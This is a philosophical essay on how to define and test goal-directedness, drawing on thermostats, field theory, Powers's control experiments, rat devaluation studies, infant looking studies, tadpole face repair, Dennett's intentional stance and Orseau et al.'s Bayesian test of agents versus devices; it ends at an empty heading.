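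According to Tugby, Adams held that the signals in a feedback system come from a representation of the target, not from the target itself. This view can also explain how a system seeks a target that is missing. A salmon may return to a stream that has dried up, and if it remembers the stream's smell, that memory can determine what it is looking for.

However, the theory doesn't always support our first impression that a decoy flare has defeated a heat-seeking missile. We would first have to know what the missile's guidance system represents. If it represents only the hottest thing in view, a missile that hits the flare has reached its goal. If it stores the outline of an aircraft and misidentifies the flare as one, the missile has failed.

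### What makes a dial represent 20 °C?

Adams must be claiming more than that we can read the thermostat's dial. Tugby stresses that the thermostat itself is supposed to have the representation, and finds it hard to believe that something so simple represents anything, except by analogy with a mind.

If someone repaints the thermostat's dial so that "25" appears where "20" used to be, the thermostat will work exactly as before, so the printed number can't be what represents the goal. The dial's position is a better candidate, because it determines when the heater comes on. But the position seems to represent 20 °C only because of what it makes the thermostat do.

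Even this doesn't always pick out one temperature. Suppose the room from the earlier example, which loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside, now has a heater that gives out 0.5 kilowatts for each degree by which the room is below 22 °C. When it is 10 °C outside, the heater settles at 1 kilowatt and the room at 20 °C. When it is 4 °C outside, they settle at 1.5 kilowatts and 19 °C. The manufacturer, knowing this, has printed "20" beside the setting. The setting could be taken to represent 22 °C, at which the heater would switch off, or 20 °C, which the room reaches on a typical day, and the engineer can describe everything that happens without deciding between them.

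In an animal, some parts can set targets for others, much as a person sets one by turning the dial. *Agency* (2024) describes action as a set of nested control systems in which higher modules determine the targets of lower ones, from simple reflexes up to learned actions. Such a target can have its effect without any outsider reading it. This answers the possible objection that the target depends on us, but it doesn't show that the target is represented, because one part can set another without representing anything, as when a timer opens a valve.

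### The charge of circularity

Tugby notes that Ehring accused the representation strategy of circularity in 1984. The dial suggests one way to develop the charge:

1. The thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C because its dial represents 20 °C.
2. The dial represents 20 °C because, in that position, it directs the thermostat towards keeping the room at 20 °C.
3. Being directed towards keeping the room at 20 °C is the same as having that goal.

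We have then explained the goal by the representation and the representation by the goal.

Garson describes a difficulty that leads to a longer circular argument. Many philosophers explain how a representation can be mistaken by saying that it fails to perform its function. But if a part's function is its contribution to the system's goals, as Tugby holds, an account of goals cannot start from representations that depend on functions, because those functions already depend on goals.

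One way to break the circle is to define functions by natural selection. A state in a cat's brain could then represent mice because similar states helped the cat's ancestors to catch them. But the accidental replica of a cat would have no representations when it first appeared, and so no goals. A thermostat has no such ancestors either, so its dial would presumably get its function from its designer, and Rosenblueth and Wiener had good reasons for not letting designers determine goals.

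Another reply avoids both functions and goals. We could say that a thermostat's setting represents the reading at which the difference between reading and setting would be zero. This is still a counterfactual, but it concerns only the thermostat instead of the whole system. An engineer can test it by warming the thermostat on a bench, where nothing that might stop the room from reaching that temperature affects the result.

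This seems to me the best reply for simple devices, although it assigns a goal of 22 °C to the heater that never gets the room that warm. It also leaves the goal partly underdetermined. The thermostat responds directly to the temperature of its metal strip, which usually matches the temperature of the room. We can't tell from the bench test which of the two temperatures the setting represents, just as we can't tell from the torpedo's course whether it is pursuing the ship or the source of the sound.

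Okasha is more hopeful about representation in general. Cognitive scientists already attribute unconscious representations to parts of organisms, and philosophers have made considerable progress in explaining what this means. Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, an inner representation is the most promising candidate. But for this account to cover a tadpole's growth into a frog, something in the tadpole, presumably in its genome, would have to represent the adult form, which is a much more controversial claim than that a rat's brain represents a maze.

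### Systems without a stored target

Some systems seem to have goals but contain nothing that obviously represents those goals. A bacterium swimming towards food compares the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a few seconds ago. It tends to keep going if the concentration has risen and to change direction if it hasn't. It doesn't need a record of where the food is or how concentrated the chemical will be there.

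The body may not fit the thermostat model either. Textbooks describe organisms as using feedback to hold important variables at fixed set points. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024) traces this idea to the cyberneticians and reports that many physiologists consider it too narrow. In principle, body temperature can stay steady because one process warms the body when it is cool and another cools it when it is warm, even if the temperature at which they balance is not stored anywhere.

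A goal could still be internal without being represented. Barandiaran and Rama use the term *attractors* for the states that habits guide behaviour towards, so they don't have to say what makes a dial represent something. But the bottom of a bowl is also an attractor for a marble, so they need their network of habits to distinguish the organism from the marble.

We can also wrongly infer a complex representation from complex behaviour. *Portia* spiders seem to plan their detours, but Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, says they use a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see. The rule may explain how a spider picks a route while looking at the walkways. When it reaches the right walkway after losing sight of the prey, something from its earlier view must still be affecting it, but that could be a direction to head in rather than a picture of the prey.

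### Direction from a surrounding field

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, look for the source of direction outside the system. In their *field theory*, a large structure surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. For a bacterium moving toward food, this field is the chemical gradient that spreads out from the food. Because the gradient is present wherever the bacterium wanders, it can guide the bacterium back after a deviation, which explains persistence. The bacterium can also enter the gradient at any point, which explains plasticity.

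McShea and Babcock accept that the bacterium needs internal machinery, but they argue that this machinery has no information of its own about where the food is. They illustrate a similar point with two watches. A mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it, while a watch that receives signals from a phone corrects itself using the time in those signals.

"External" here means outside the thing that the field guides. In a fruit fly embryo, for example, the chemical gradients that guide the development of the body's segments are outside the cells they guide but inside the embryo. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, also distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness, and hold that how much agency a thing has depends on the number and depth of the fields inside it. On this view, a marble in a bowl has a goal because gravity guides it to the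 bottom, but it has no relevant fields inside it, whereas a dung beetle has many.

An attraction of the theory is that we can test it by changing the field.

| Guided thing | Field | Expected result of removing the field |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium near food | Chemical gradient | It swims, but in no overall direction |
| Young sunflower | Sunlight | Its head stops following a path across the sky |
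| Dung beetle leaving a dung pile | Light from the Milky Way | It loses its straight course |
| Torpedo | Sound from a ship | It stops steering towards the ship |

If we reverse the gradient instead of removing it, the bacterium should turn round. A system with an internal target might behave differently in some cases. For example, a torpedo that had stored the ship's position could keep heading there after the ship's engines stopped.

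The sunflower is less straightforward than the table suggests. *Field goals*, a conference abstract about the theory, says that without the sun's rays the head would have no direction and would stop moving. But young sunflowers turn back towards the east during the night. McShea and Babcock could attribute this to the plant's internal clock, since they think that fields mostly inside the organism govern daily rhythms. That may be right, but then the movement continues without the external field, and the prediction is harder to test unless we can identify the internal one. *Purpose agency and field theory*, the John Templeton Foundation's description of a project to develop the theory, says that more work is needed on what counts as a directing field and how fields direct things.

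A field also doesn't determine a goal by itself. A light-seeking machine and a light-avoiding machine can respond to the same lamp, so the difference between their goals must lie in the machines. The dung beetle uses the Milky Way to keep a straight course, but its goal is to get its ball of dung away from other beetles. The torpedo described by Lee and McShea is in the sound fields of both the whales and the ship, so something other than sound has to make the ship its goal and the whales a distraction.

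### Plans for absent things

Field theory has the most trouble explaining plans. A woman in her kitchen can plan to get a carton of milk even though no field reaches her from it, and someone can plan to find an element that couldn't exist and so couldn't produce a field.

McShea and Babcock describe a man walking to the post office to send a letter. A neighbour stops him to chat and a dog chases him off the pavement, but he gets back on course. They suggest that his desire is a field in his brain, perhaps a pattern of neural activity, that surrounds and guides the mechanisms for thinking and moving. They mean "surrounds" literally, so the desire would have to be physically larger than the mechanisms inside it. They call the proposal speculative and say it lacks positive support, although nothing known about the brain contradicts it.

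Even if McShea and Babcock are right, the field is inside the person. The field also has to be a desire to go to the post office rather than the bakery next door, and its size doesn't explain that. The obvious explanation is that it represents the post office. McShea and Babcock say that animal wanting seems to involve representations of the future. Field theory may therefore explain how a desire keeps someone on course, but it needs something like Adams's representation to explain what the desire is for.

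### What causes the behaviour and what an observer must know

Internal states cause goal-directed behaviour in people, thermostats and bacteria, and McShea and Babcock don't deny this. But it doesn't follow that an observer has to know those states before attributing a goal.

Suppose a thermostat in a locked box is set to either 40 or 45 °C. It is 10 °C outside, and the heater's maximum output of 2 kilowatts can only warm the room to 30 °C. The heater runs at full power with either setting, so we can't learn the setting by watching the room. But we can bring in a second heater that gives out 1.2 kilowatts, so that the room would settle at 42 °C with both at full power. The thermostat will reduce its own heater's output before the room gets that warm if it is set to 40 °C, but not if it is set to 45 °C. We can therefore find out which temperature the thermostat was failing to reach without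 opening the box, even though the setting inside the box causes the difference.

Looking inside seems more necessary for Ehring's bird, if it would only ever wound its prey. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a state in its brain and says that it represents a kill. She needs a reason to think it represents a kill rather than a wound. She might have found the same state in related birds that do kill their prey, which would be evidence from inside the bird. But she would have learned what the state represents by watching what the other birds do.

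## Experiments that test for a goal from outside

We could find the setting of the thermostat in the locked box because we already knew it was controlling temperature. With an animal or a person, an experimenter first has to work out what the system is controlling. William Powers, a physicist and engineer who applied control theory to psychology, described a way to do this.

### Disturbing what a system keeps steady

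The *test for the controlled variable* has four steps:

1. Guess which quantity the system is keeping steady.
2. Disturb that quantity, and calculate how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance.
3. Measure how much it really varies. If it varies much less than expected, the system is probably controlling it.
4. Stop the system from sensing the quantity, and check that the control breaks down.

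Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, reported six experiments of this kind with people. A practised subject held a stick that moved a short bar of light, the cursor, up and down a screen. A computer also moved the cursor, using a slowly changing random number that the subject could not see. The cursor's position was the sum of the two influences:

c = h + d

where c is the position of the cursor, h is the position of the handle and d is the disturbance.

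In the first experiment, Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the centre of the screen. In a typical one-minute run, the cursor strayed by only about 2 per cent of the full scale, while the handle moved in an almost perfect mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between the handle and the disturbance was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, and Powers often reached 0.998. But the cursor's correlations with the handle and with the disturbance were both normally below 0.1.

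This is puzzling because subjects could detect the disturbance only by watching the cursor. A psychologist who looked for whatever correlated best with the hand's movements would have dismissed the cursor, the one thing the subject was responding to.

The cursor's small range of movement does not explain the low correlation, since a small wobble can match a large one perfectly in shape. The explanation is in how the subjects made their corrections. Powers's data suggested that the handle's position depended on the error accumulated so far. The error at any moment therefore affected how fast the handle was moving more than where it was. Suppose the disturbance swings slowly up and down between 10 and −10:

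| Moment | Disturbance | Handle | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance passes zero on the way up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disturbance is at its highest | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Disturbance passes zero on the way down | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Disturbance is at its lowest | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The cursor is furthest from its target when the disturbance is changing fastest, and exactly on target when the disturbance is largest. Over these four moments, the correlation between disturbance and handle is −0.995. The cursor's correlation is 0 with the disturbance and about 0.1 with the handle, although the cursor guides the handle throughout.

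So an observer should look for a quantity that stays steady while the actions that affect it vary. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes a similar point about cruise control. If we know that a car is holding a constant speed, we can predict when it will arrive but not how much fuel it will burn, because fuel use has to vary with the hills and the wind.

The subject can choose the target, and the target can move. Powers also asked subjects to hold the cursor at another height of their choice, and to move it in a slow rhythm. When he turned on the disturbance during the rhythmic task, the handle began to move irregularly but the cursor kept its rhythm, so a film of the subject's hand alone would have shown little sign of a goal.

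### Choosing between several goals

Another of these experiments shows how disturbances can reduce underdetermination. The screen showed four cursors, each with its own random disturbance. The subject picked one and used the handle to hold it steady. The handle moved all four cursors at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the other two, so an observer could not tell from its movements alone which one the subject had picked.

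Powers identified it with a stability factor,

S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

where V_exp is the variance we would expect in a cursor's position if the handle's movements were unrelated to its disturbance, and V_obs is the variance observed. If nobody is controlling the cursor, the two should be about equal and S should be near 0. For controlled cursors, S was typically between −4 and −9, which means that they moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. For the others, it was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it. Covering the other cursors made no difference.

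But the test can only confirm a goal the experimenter has thought of. In the last experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold steady some feature of the display other than the position of one cursor. Most were baffled at first, but eventually saw that they could, for example, keep two cursors level while both wandered up and down. An experimenter who calculated S for each cursor separately could easily have missed this goal.

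The test also reveals little about how a system pursues its goal. When Powers changed how the handle affected the cursor, subjects adjusted their movements to compensate, and most didn't notice that anything was different. The relationship between disturbance and handle followed from the equipment and the goal, whatever was happening in the subject's brain. A computer model with three levels of control produced results that Powers could not distinguish from a real subject's, except for the first move.

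Covering a system's sensor helps distinguish a thermostat from a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Wrapping a thermostat in insulation stops it from controlling the room's temperature but leaves the heater and the room as they were. We can't cover anything similar to stop the marble from rolling back while leaving the bowl intact. The test requires us to find where the system does its sensing, which we can often do by covering one thing after another.

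A more serious limitation is that the test detects a goal only when the system is succeeding at it. On days too cold for the thermostat's heater to keep up, the test would find no control, even though the thermostat is still set to 20 °C. We could wait for milder weather, but a test that works while the system is failing would be better.

### Making the outcome unattractive

Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran such a test on rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and also gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then taught one group to dislike the food it had earned, and a control group to dislike the other food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food, which psychologists call an *extinction test*. The rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed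 less than the control group.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a typical way to produce the dislike. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free deliveries of the food they had worked for, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A comparison group received the same food but was injected with harmless salt water. A day after the last injection, each rat spent ten minutes with the lever but no food.

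This procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, distinguishes two explanations of why a rat presses the lever. The rat may press to get the food, or it may press out of *habit*, because past rewards have strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, much as Thorndike thought. Such a habit does not depend on whether the rat still likes the food.

Illness after eating gives the rat a reason to avoid the food, but no experience of pressing the lever and getting something nasty. A rat that presses out of habit should therefore press as much as before, while one that presses to get the food should press less, so a drop in pressing is evidence that the food was the goal.

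The test must not provide food, because a rat pressing out of habit could then discover that pressing now produced something it disliked, and stop for that reason. *Stimulus control of habits* reports what looks like such a case. Rats that had learned to dislike sucrose pellets pressed just as much as other rats when no pellets came. When the experimenters brought the pellets back, the rats that disliked them pressed less, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. These rats clearly disliked the pellets, but that had not reduced their pressing while no pellets came.

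Withholding the food also separates having a goal from reaching it. In Adams and Dickinson's test, no rat in either group got any food, so a difference in success cannot explain why one group pressed more. The control rats that went on pressing had a goal and were failing to reach it. We know this because they pressed more than rats for which the same food had lost its appeal. Watching the control rats alone couldn't have shown it, because rats pressing out of habit would also have gone on pressing.

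### Ruling out other explanations

Rats that have been ill might just be less active, so Adams and Dickinson gave both groups an aversion, the control group to the free food and the other group to the earned food. They also let the rats earn food again afterwards, and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Later experimenters often use two levers that produce different foods. They let a rat eat as much as it wants of one food, then offer it both levers, though neither now delivers food. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, whether or not they had previously received cocaine. General tiredness or loss of appetite cannot easily explain why a rat prefers one lever when both are available.

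*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* scores this kind of test with a devaluation index:

(V − D) / (V + D)

where V is the number of presses for the food that has kept its value and D is the number for the devalued food. A rat that pressed 30 times for one and 10 times for the other would score 0.5. A rat that pressed 20 times for each would score 0.

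A low score could mean that the rat was pressing out of habit, as researchers often assume, but it could also mean that the rat had forgotten which lever produced which food, or that it still wanted the food after eating it for an hour. Experimenters therefore usually check afterwards that the rat avoids the devalued food. This check may not be enough, because a rat sometimes has to taste a food in its new condition, such as when it is no longer hungry, before its pressing changes. Until then, it may be pressing to get a food that it would no longer want once it had it. A drop in pressing is therefore stronger evidence for a goal than the absence of a drop is for a habit.

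A rat that presses the lever out of habit may still have a goal. If it walks to the lever from anywhere in the cage and presses with whichever paw is closer, pressing the lever could itself be the goal. The devaluation test shows only that the food is not the goal. Okasha therefore distinguishes the sense of "goal-directed" common in research on animal behaviour, which involves a represented goal, from the wider sense that biologists and philosophers debated in the mid-twentieth century.

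Adams and Dickinson discussed their results in terms of whether the rat's learning includes any record of the food. Since there was no food in the cage, something in the rat must have carried the effect of the illness over to its pressing. This conclusion comes from the experiment, which didn't have to assume an internal representation because the experimenters only had to feed the rats, make some of them ill and count the presses.

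### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Another test makes the action useless without making the food less attractive. Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses the lever, and no chance in any second when it doesn't. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets, so that the chance is also 5 per cent in seconds without a press. Pressing is still followed by food as often as before, but it no longer makes food more likely.

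Experimenters can remove the link between a rat's pressing a lever and getting food by giving it food just as often when it doesn't press as when it does. If the rat presses to get food, it should gradually stop, but if it has a habit that depends only on food having followed pressing, the change should make little difference. The psychologist Lynn Hammond reported in 1980 that rats do press less when experimenters remove the link.

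Powers's analysis suggests another possible reason for the drop. He proposed that a rat controls the rate at which it receives food. If r is the rate it maintains, n is the number of presses that each pellet costs and f is the rate of free pellets, then

presses per minute = n(r − f)

If a rat keeps its intake at 3 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it would press 30 times a minute. With 1 free pellet a minute it would press 20 times, and with 3 free pellets it would stop. Pressing would still produce pellets, but the rat would have less need to press.

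Both explanations say the rat's goal is to get food, but only one says the rat has learned that pressing has become useless. An experimenter can test which is right by taking away all the food after the training with free pellets. A rat that stopped pressing only because it had enough food should start again, while a rat that learned that pressing makes no difference should press less than one that never had free pellets.

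### How infants recognise goals

People usually attribute goals without doing experiments. Studies suggest that infants may do this partly by noticing whether a movement is efficient, possibly before they know anything about beliefs and desires.

In 1995 the psychologists György Gergely, Zoltán Nádasdy, Gergely Csibra and Szilvia Bíró showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a barrier. They repeated it until the infants lost interest, then showed two new animations without the barrier. In one, the small circle made the same jump as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen that movement many times. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way did not look longer at the jump.

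Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, so the first group seems to have expected the circle to take the most direct route available. Gergely and Csibra later argued that infants can form this expectation from what they can see of the action, the end it leads to and the obstacles in the way. On this view, an infant does not have to think that the circle wants anything.

In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, infants watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, so that the hand could either follow its old path to the other toy or take a new path to the original one. Both six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the other toy, which suggests that they had connected the reach with the toy more than with the place. The infants did not show this pattern when a rod or a mechanical claw replaced the hand.

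Other laboratories have found similar results, but researchers dispute what they mean. In 1999, Csibra and colleagues found the expectation of efficient movement in 9-month-olds but not in 6-month-olds, while Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke reported it in 6-month-olds in 2017. Woodward's results with the rod suggest that infants attribute goals mainly to people, but Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found in 2005 that 5-month-olds seemed to attribute a goal to a box that moved by itself.

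Studies that track where infants look in advance have given less support to the view that they attribute goals. Markus Paulus and colleagues reported in 2011 that infants expected a figure to take the path it had usually taken before, even after a shorter one had opened up. In 2019 Kerstin Ganglmayer and colleagues repeated an eye-tracking version of Woodward's experiment and found that infants looked ahead to the hand's old destination, not the toy's new position. Perhaps infants can recognise that an action is odd once they have seen it, but cannot yet use a goal to predict what will happen. Or perhaps they look longer at odd actions for some simpler reason.

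Even if the original interpretation is right, these experiments are evidence about the people who attribute goals, not about the things themselves. The circles were drawings on a screen, and the small one would have followed its animated path even if the large one had disappeared. Efficiency is also a fallible clue, since a falling stone takes a very direct route to the ground. To find out whether something adjusts its route to reach an end, we have to move the barrier ourselves and see what happens.

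### Testing cells and tissues

Some biologists want to apply this kind of test to parts of organisms. Levin and Resnik (2026) say in *Mind Everywhere* that an agent promotes a goal by acting to achieve it, even if it never succeeds and never could. On their view, a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries. They say that having a goal requires at least persistence and plasticity, so a thermostat can have one but a piece of granite cannot. They also call cells and tissues intelligent, but mean only that cells and tissues can reach a goal in different ways, and do not claim that cells are conscious.

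They insist that an experimenter must interfere with a tissue's development to establish that the tissue has a goal. Watching it develop is not enough, however complicated the process looks. One of their examples is newts with extra sets of chromosomes, whose cells are abnormally large. *Bioelectric networks*, a 2023 article by Levin, explains that the newts still form kidney tubules of normal size, usually by using fewer cells. When the cells are truly huge and can no longer cooperate in the usual way, a cell bends around itself to form the tube.

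Levin's article also discusses tadpoles with deformed faces, whose organs move along unusual paths but still end up in roughly the normal arrangement. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues studied this ability in detail in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019). They deformed the faces of frog embryos in four ways. Three groups spent part of their early development in a solution of thioridazine, ethanol or a drug called ICI 118,551. The fourth received an injection that hinders cartilage formation. The researchers then compared the tadpoles with untreated ones at several stages before they began to turn into frogs.

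At the first of these stages, more than 60 per cent of the tadpoles exposed to thioridazine had severely malformed facial cartilage, but only 13 per cent did a few stages later. The angle between their nostrils and the midline of the head went from more than 10 degrees off normal to less than 3. In the ethanol group, the proportion with severe defects fell from 24 to 12 per cent. In the group that had the injection, the proportion with noticeable defects fell from about 80 to 43 per cent.

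Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles in the thioridazine group. Most of those that started with misshapen eyes came to match the untreated tadpoles, which suggests that deformities did not become rarer at later stages just because the worst affected tadpoles had died. The researchers concluded that the cartilage was changing shape to reach a "target morphology", meaning a normal face.

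The ICI 118,551 group did not recover, and between 90 and 98 per cent of these tadpoles had severe defects at every stage. Pinet and colleagues suggested that tadpoles can reshape cartilage but cannot replace it when it is missing. This does not explain a later result in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025). Tadpoles exposed to ivermectin, a drug that kills parasitic worms, had cartilage that was squashed together but still present, yet their faces stayed deformed or got worse. Their eyes were a normal shape at the early stage but abnormal later.

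### Does the face have a goal?

The recovery from thioridazine is good evidence of plasticity, since deformed and normal faces end up much alike. But the disturbance ended long before the recovery. A marble also returns to the bottom of its bowl after a single push, and the room with the fixed heater recovers from a draught. Perhaps normal growth simply makes early differences matter less. Pinet and colleagues found that some measurements became less variable with age even in untreated tadpoles.

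They also found increased activity in two genes for enzymes that break down and remodel tissue. Jones and colleagues later saw a slight increase in the activity of these genes in tadpoles that were correcting their defects, but not in those exposed to ivermectin. This suggests that recovering tadpoles do something extra in response to the damage, but we have to measure gene activity to detect it.

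The newts are a better test because their cells stay large throughout development, so the disturbance never goes away. Levin and Resnik's other main example also involves a lasting disturbance. Flatworms called planaria lose their heads when experimenters put them in a barium solution, but soon grow new heads that tolerate it. Levin and Resnik describe barium as a completely new kind of stress for these worms. If that is right, natural selection cannot have given them a ready-made response to it.

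The failures are harder to interpret. On Levin and Resnik's definition, a tadpole with a permanently deformed face may still have the goal of forming a normal one. Ivermectin might have damaged the means of correction or changed the goal, or there may never have been a goal. Devaluation experiments avoid this problem by comparing animals that want the outcome with animals that do not. There is no obvious way to devalue a normal face for a tadpole's cartilage, although Levin and Resnik hope biologists will learn to rewrite the goals they think tissues store.

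Bourrat and Barron object to attributing goals to tissues, since most tissues, like most organs, fail their test of being moved to a random place. They think it is a mistake to credit a part with a goal that belongs to the whole. On this view, if anything has the goal of forming a normal face, it is the tadpole. The experiments don't show whether any such goal belongs to the tissue or the tadpole, because the face was attached to a tadpole in all of them.

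They also warn that biologists who describe something as if it had a goal can end up believing that it does. For example, people once explained the behaviour of worker bees by saying that their role was to serve the queen, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control her.

Levin and Resnik anticipate the objection that tissues only follow the laws of chemistry, and reply that brains do too. That is a good answer, but it only removes a reason for denying that tissues have goals. Their positive argument is that thinking in terms of goals leads to discoveries and makes living systems easier to control. They mention an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment led to a year and a half of leg regrowth. This is impressive, but a small cause can have a large and lasting effect without any goal, as when a dropped match starts a forest fire. The case would be stronger if the experimenters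 had also blocked the leg's usual way of growing and found that it grew by another route.

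## Goals as an observer's best predictive model

Levin and Resnik attribute goals to tissues mainly because doing so helps biologists predict and control how the tissues behave. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this kind of usefulness the test of having a goal. On his view, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it pursues the goal rationally, given what it believes.

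When we predict what something will do by attributing goals to it, we take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*. He described it as interpreting an entity's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). In the *physical stance*, we predict what something will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Dennett also described a *design stance*, which lets us predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing how it works.

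Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, turn on the heater" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The third is a game-playing computer, such as the network in the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a long list of numbers, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can predict that it will make strong moves.

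The stance allows for failure, since we can predict a losing player's moves by assuming that she wants to win. It also allows for goals whose object does not exist. We can predict that a chemist will test another sample by assuming that she wants to find an element and believes it exists, even if there is no such element. These beliefs and desires are part of whichever description best predicts what she does, and they need not be separate items in her head that we have to discover first.

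### Real patterns

One objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict every movement of a cat from its atoms, without mentioning mice. The cat would then seem to have a goal only for observers who can't do that calculation.

Dennett replied that the patterns exist whether or not anyone uses them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing. A million digits that alternate between 1 and 0 have a short description even if nobody looks for it. Similarly, a cat can reach a mouse by many routes, and someone who calculated each route from the cat's atoms could miss what the routes have in common.

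This also explains why a river does not want to reach the sea. Attributing that goal to the river predicts its course no better than "water runs downhill" does, and would wrongly lead an observer to expect that the river might climb a low bank to take a short cut.

The reply still leaves some choice, because two descriptions may fit about equally well but produce different errors. Dennett accepted that two observers could then attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, with no further fact to make one of them right. This is much easier to accept about a newborn or a thermostat than about ourselves.

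### Fact, bias or heuristic?

Okasha asks whether goal attributions in biology state objective facts, reflect a human bias, or serve as a useful heuristic. The answer differs for three kinds of attribution.

| What biologists claim | Example | Okasha's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A process is directed at an end | A tadpole becomes a frog | Doubtful as a fact, unless such processes share something internal |
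| An animal acts on something like beliefs and desires | A plover feigns a broken wing to lead a predator from its young | Probably a fact about some animals, a bias about others |
| An organism is like an agent pursuing survival and reproduction | A rat kills malformed young because it doesn't want to waste resources on them | Usually a metaphor, but a valuable heuristic |

On Okasha's account, the heuristic works because an organism's traits mostly contribute to a single overall goal. He calls this *unity of purpose*, and it sometimes breaks down. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep, but harms the ant. Yet the ant's other behaviour, such as foraging, still helps it to survive. A biologist who treated the infected ant as one agent with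 one goal would predict its evening behaviour poorly.

The heuristic can fail like this, so its success elsewhere is informative. Okasha says it captures "a real pattern in nature", which makes the distinction between a heuristic and a fact less sharp than his question implies. Dennett goes further and denies that there is any sharp line between really having intentions and behaving as if one had them. Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right, but adds that a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side. Even if the line were sharp, no experiment could distinguish an animal with real intentions from one that behaved in every way as if it had them.

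### A creature and a light

We can calculate how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour. Suppose a small creature can turn left or right, and in ten trials it turns towards a lamp nine times and away once. We can compare how probable this exact sequence is under two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It seeks the light but slips 10 per cent of the time | 0.9⁹ × 0.1 | 0.0387 |
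| It turns at random, like a tossed coin | 0.5¹⁰ | 0.00098 |

Both numbers are small because any particular sequence of ten turns is improbable, but the comparison depends only on their ratio, which is about 40. By Bayes' rule, we multiply our prior odds by this ratio. If we thought the two hypotheses equally likely, the odds are now 40 to 1 that the creature seeks the light. If we had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against, they are still 25 to 1 against.

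If the lamp was always on the left, the hypothesis "it turns left but slips 10 per cent of the time" also gives the sequence a probability of 0.0387. More trials with the lamp on the left would never distinguish this hypothesis from light-seeking, so we should move the lamp to the right. If the creature again turns towards it in nine trials out of ten, the light-seeking hypothesis gives the new sequence a probability of 0.0387, about 43 million times the left-turning hypothesis's 0.1⁹ × 0.9.

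### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues developed this kind of comparison into a general test. They define a *device* as something that follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as something that has a goal and usually takes the action that best serves it. An observer lists the possible devices and agents, and works out the average probability that each list gives to the behaviour. If she thought agents and devices equally likely beforehand, then

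P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average for the agents and D is the average for the devices.

The light example assumed a slip rate of 10 per cent, the rate that best fits the data. An observer wouldn't know the rate in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over all rates from 0 to 100 per cent. The original sequence then has a probability of 1/110, or 0.0091, under light-seeking. That is about 9 times its probability under random turning, compared with 40 times when the slip rate was fixed at 10 per cent.

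Now suppose the rival is a device with a separate turning habit for each position of the lamp, and we don't know how strong either habit is. If the lamp is always on the left, only one habit matters and D is also 1/110, so the probability of an agent is one half. If the lamp is on each side five times, and the one mistake occurs when it is on the right, D falls to 1/6 × 1/30, or 1/180. A is still 1/110, so the probability of an agent rises to 62 per cent. The agent hypothesis predicts the behaviour better because one goal covers both positions, whereas the device needs two habits that happen to match. This advantage would usually grow with more kinds of situation. Bennett preferred one goal to a long list of mechanistic laws for much the same reason.

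Orseau and colleagues tried their test on a simulated triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, while the devices reacted to their last move and whatever was directly in front of them, for example by following walls. Some of the triangle's paths fitted a device better than an agent, and others fitted an agent better. A triangle that changed its goal partway could still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

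The result depends on which devices the observer includes. If she includes every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight, some of the "devices" will be planners with a goal written into them. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planner to the description, so the evidence for an agent has a fixed upper limit. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs for long running times as well as for length. They also say that the resulting probability is subjective.

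### A goal for every system

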